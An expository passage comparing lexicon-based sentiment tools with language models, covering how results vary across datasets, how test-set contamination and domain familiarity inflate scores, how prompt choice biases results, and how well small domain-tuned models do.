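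Results varied widely around the average from one dataset to another. For Jev, one of the leading zero-shot systems, the mean difference from in-domain training was −1.1 points, but the 95% prediction interval for a new dataset ran from −22 to +20 points. Either approach could therefore do much better than the other on a dataset outside the study. GPT-6 Luna's scores ranged from 50 to 85 out of 100, a 35-point spread similar to VADER's in SentiBench. Luna's scores are for identifying emotions, which is harder than classifying polarity, and the datasets probably use different emotion categories, so the spread can't be applied directly to polarity classification. Still, a model with very broad training can evidently have uneven results across datasets.

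### Test reviews in the training data

Many popular test sets have been on the web for over a decade, and review sites print the star rating next to the text. The web pages used to train a language model may therefore include the test reviews together with their labels. This overlap, called contamination, can make a model look better at classifying new text than it is.

The effect on accuracy is easy to calculate if the model remembers some labels perfectly. Let c be the share of test texts whose labels it remembers and a its accuracy on the others. Then

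measured accuracy = c + (1 − c)a.

Suppose a language model scores 95% on a public set of reviews and a lexicon scores 75%. If the model has memorised a fifth of the labels, its accuracy on the other reviews is (95 − 20) / 0.8, or about 94%. It would need to have memorised four fifths of the labels for its accuracy on the rest to fall to the lexicon's 75%. Memorised labels could therefore explain a small gap between two language models, but they are unlikely to explain a 20-point lead over a lexicon.

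A less obvious form of contamination, which may matter more, is training on other text from the same domain as the test set. A model trained on millions of rated film reviews has learned how film reviewers write and what they mean by three stars, even if the test reviews were not in its training data. Its score on film reviews is then closer to an in-domain result. This doesn't matter to someone who wants to classify film reviews, but the score could mislead someone who wants to classify hospital notes or a company's internal surveys, which are rarely on the web.

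Unpublished texts and texts that appeared after the model's training data ends are a better test. New texts may also be harder, so a lexicon is useful as a control, because its values don't change and it can't have memorised the old texts. Suppose the language model falls from 95% on old reviews to 89% on new ones, while the lexicon falls from 75% to 74%. If the added difficulty lowers both scores equally, about 5 of the 6 points come from the model's familiarity with the old reviews. The control fails if the lexicon's builders took words from the old reviews, as SO-CAL's did from Epinions 1.

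### Prompts, labelling rules and small models

The wording of a prompt also affects the result. For example, the prompt has to define "neutral", and a different definition can move many texts from one class to another. A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the best one has used the test labels to choose it, which is the same problem as with Aue and Gamon's 24 settings. *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* avoids this by averaging each model's scores over four versions of the prompt.

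Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-4.1's accuracy on the health posts by 3 points. This kind of adaptation takes little effort, but the examples are labelled texts, so the result is no longer zero-shot. In a fair comparison, the same labels would also be used to set the lexicon's cut-off. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, 250 labels improved the lexicons by 3 to 7 points. A handful of examples would be too few to set a cut-off reliably, whereas a language model can sometimes infer a labelling rule from two or three.

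A lexicon always gives the same text the same score, which is a practical advantage. De and colleagues list model variability among the open problems of sentiment analysis with language models. They also find that although large language models do well without task-specific training, smaller models that have it remain competitive on standard benchmarks.

A lexicon adapted to the target domain can still outperform a language model that has not been adapted to it. Under those conditions, SentiStrength-SE beat GPT-4o-mini, a small model, on developers' GitHub comments.
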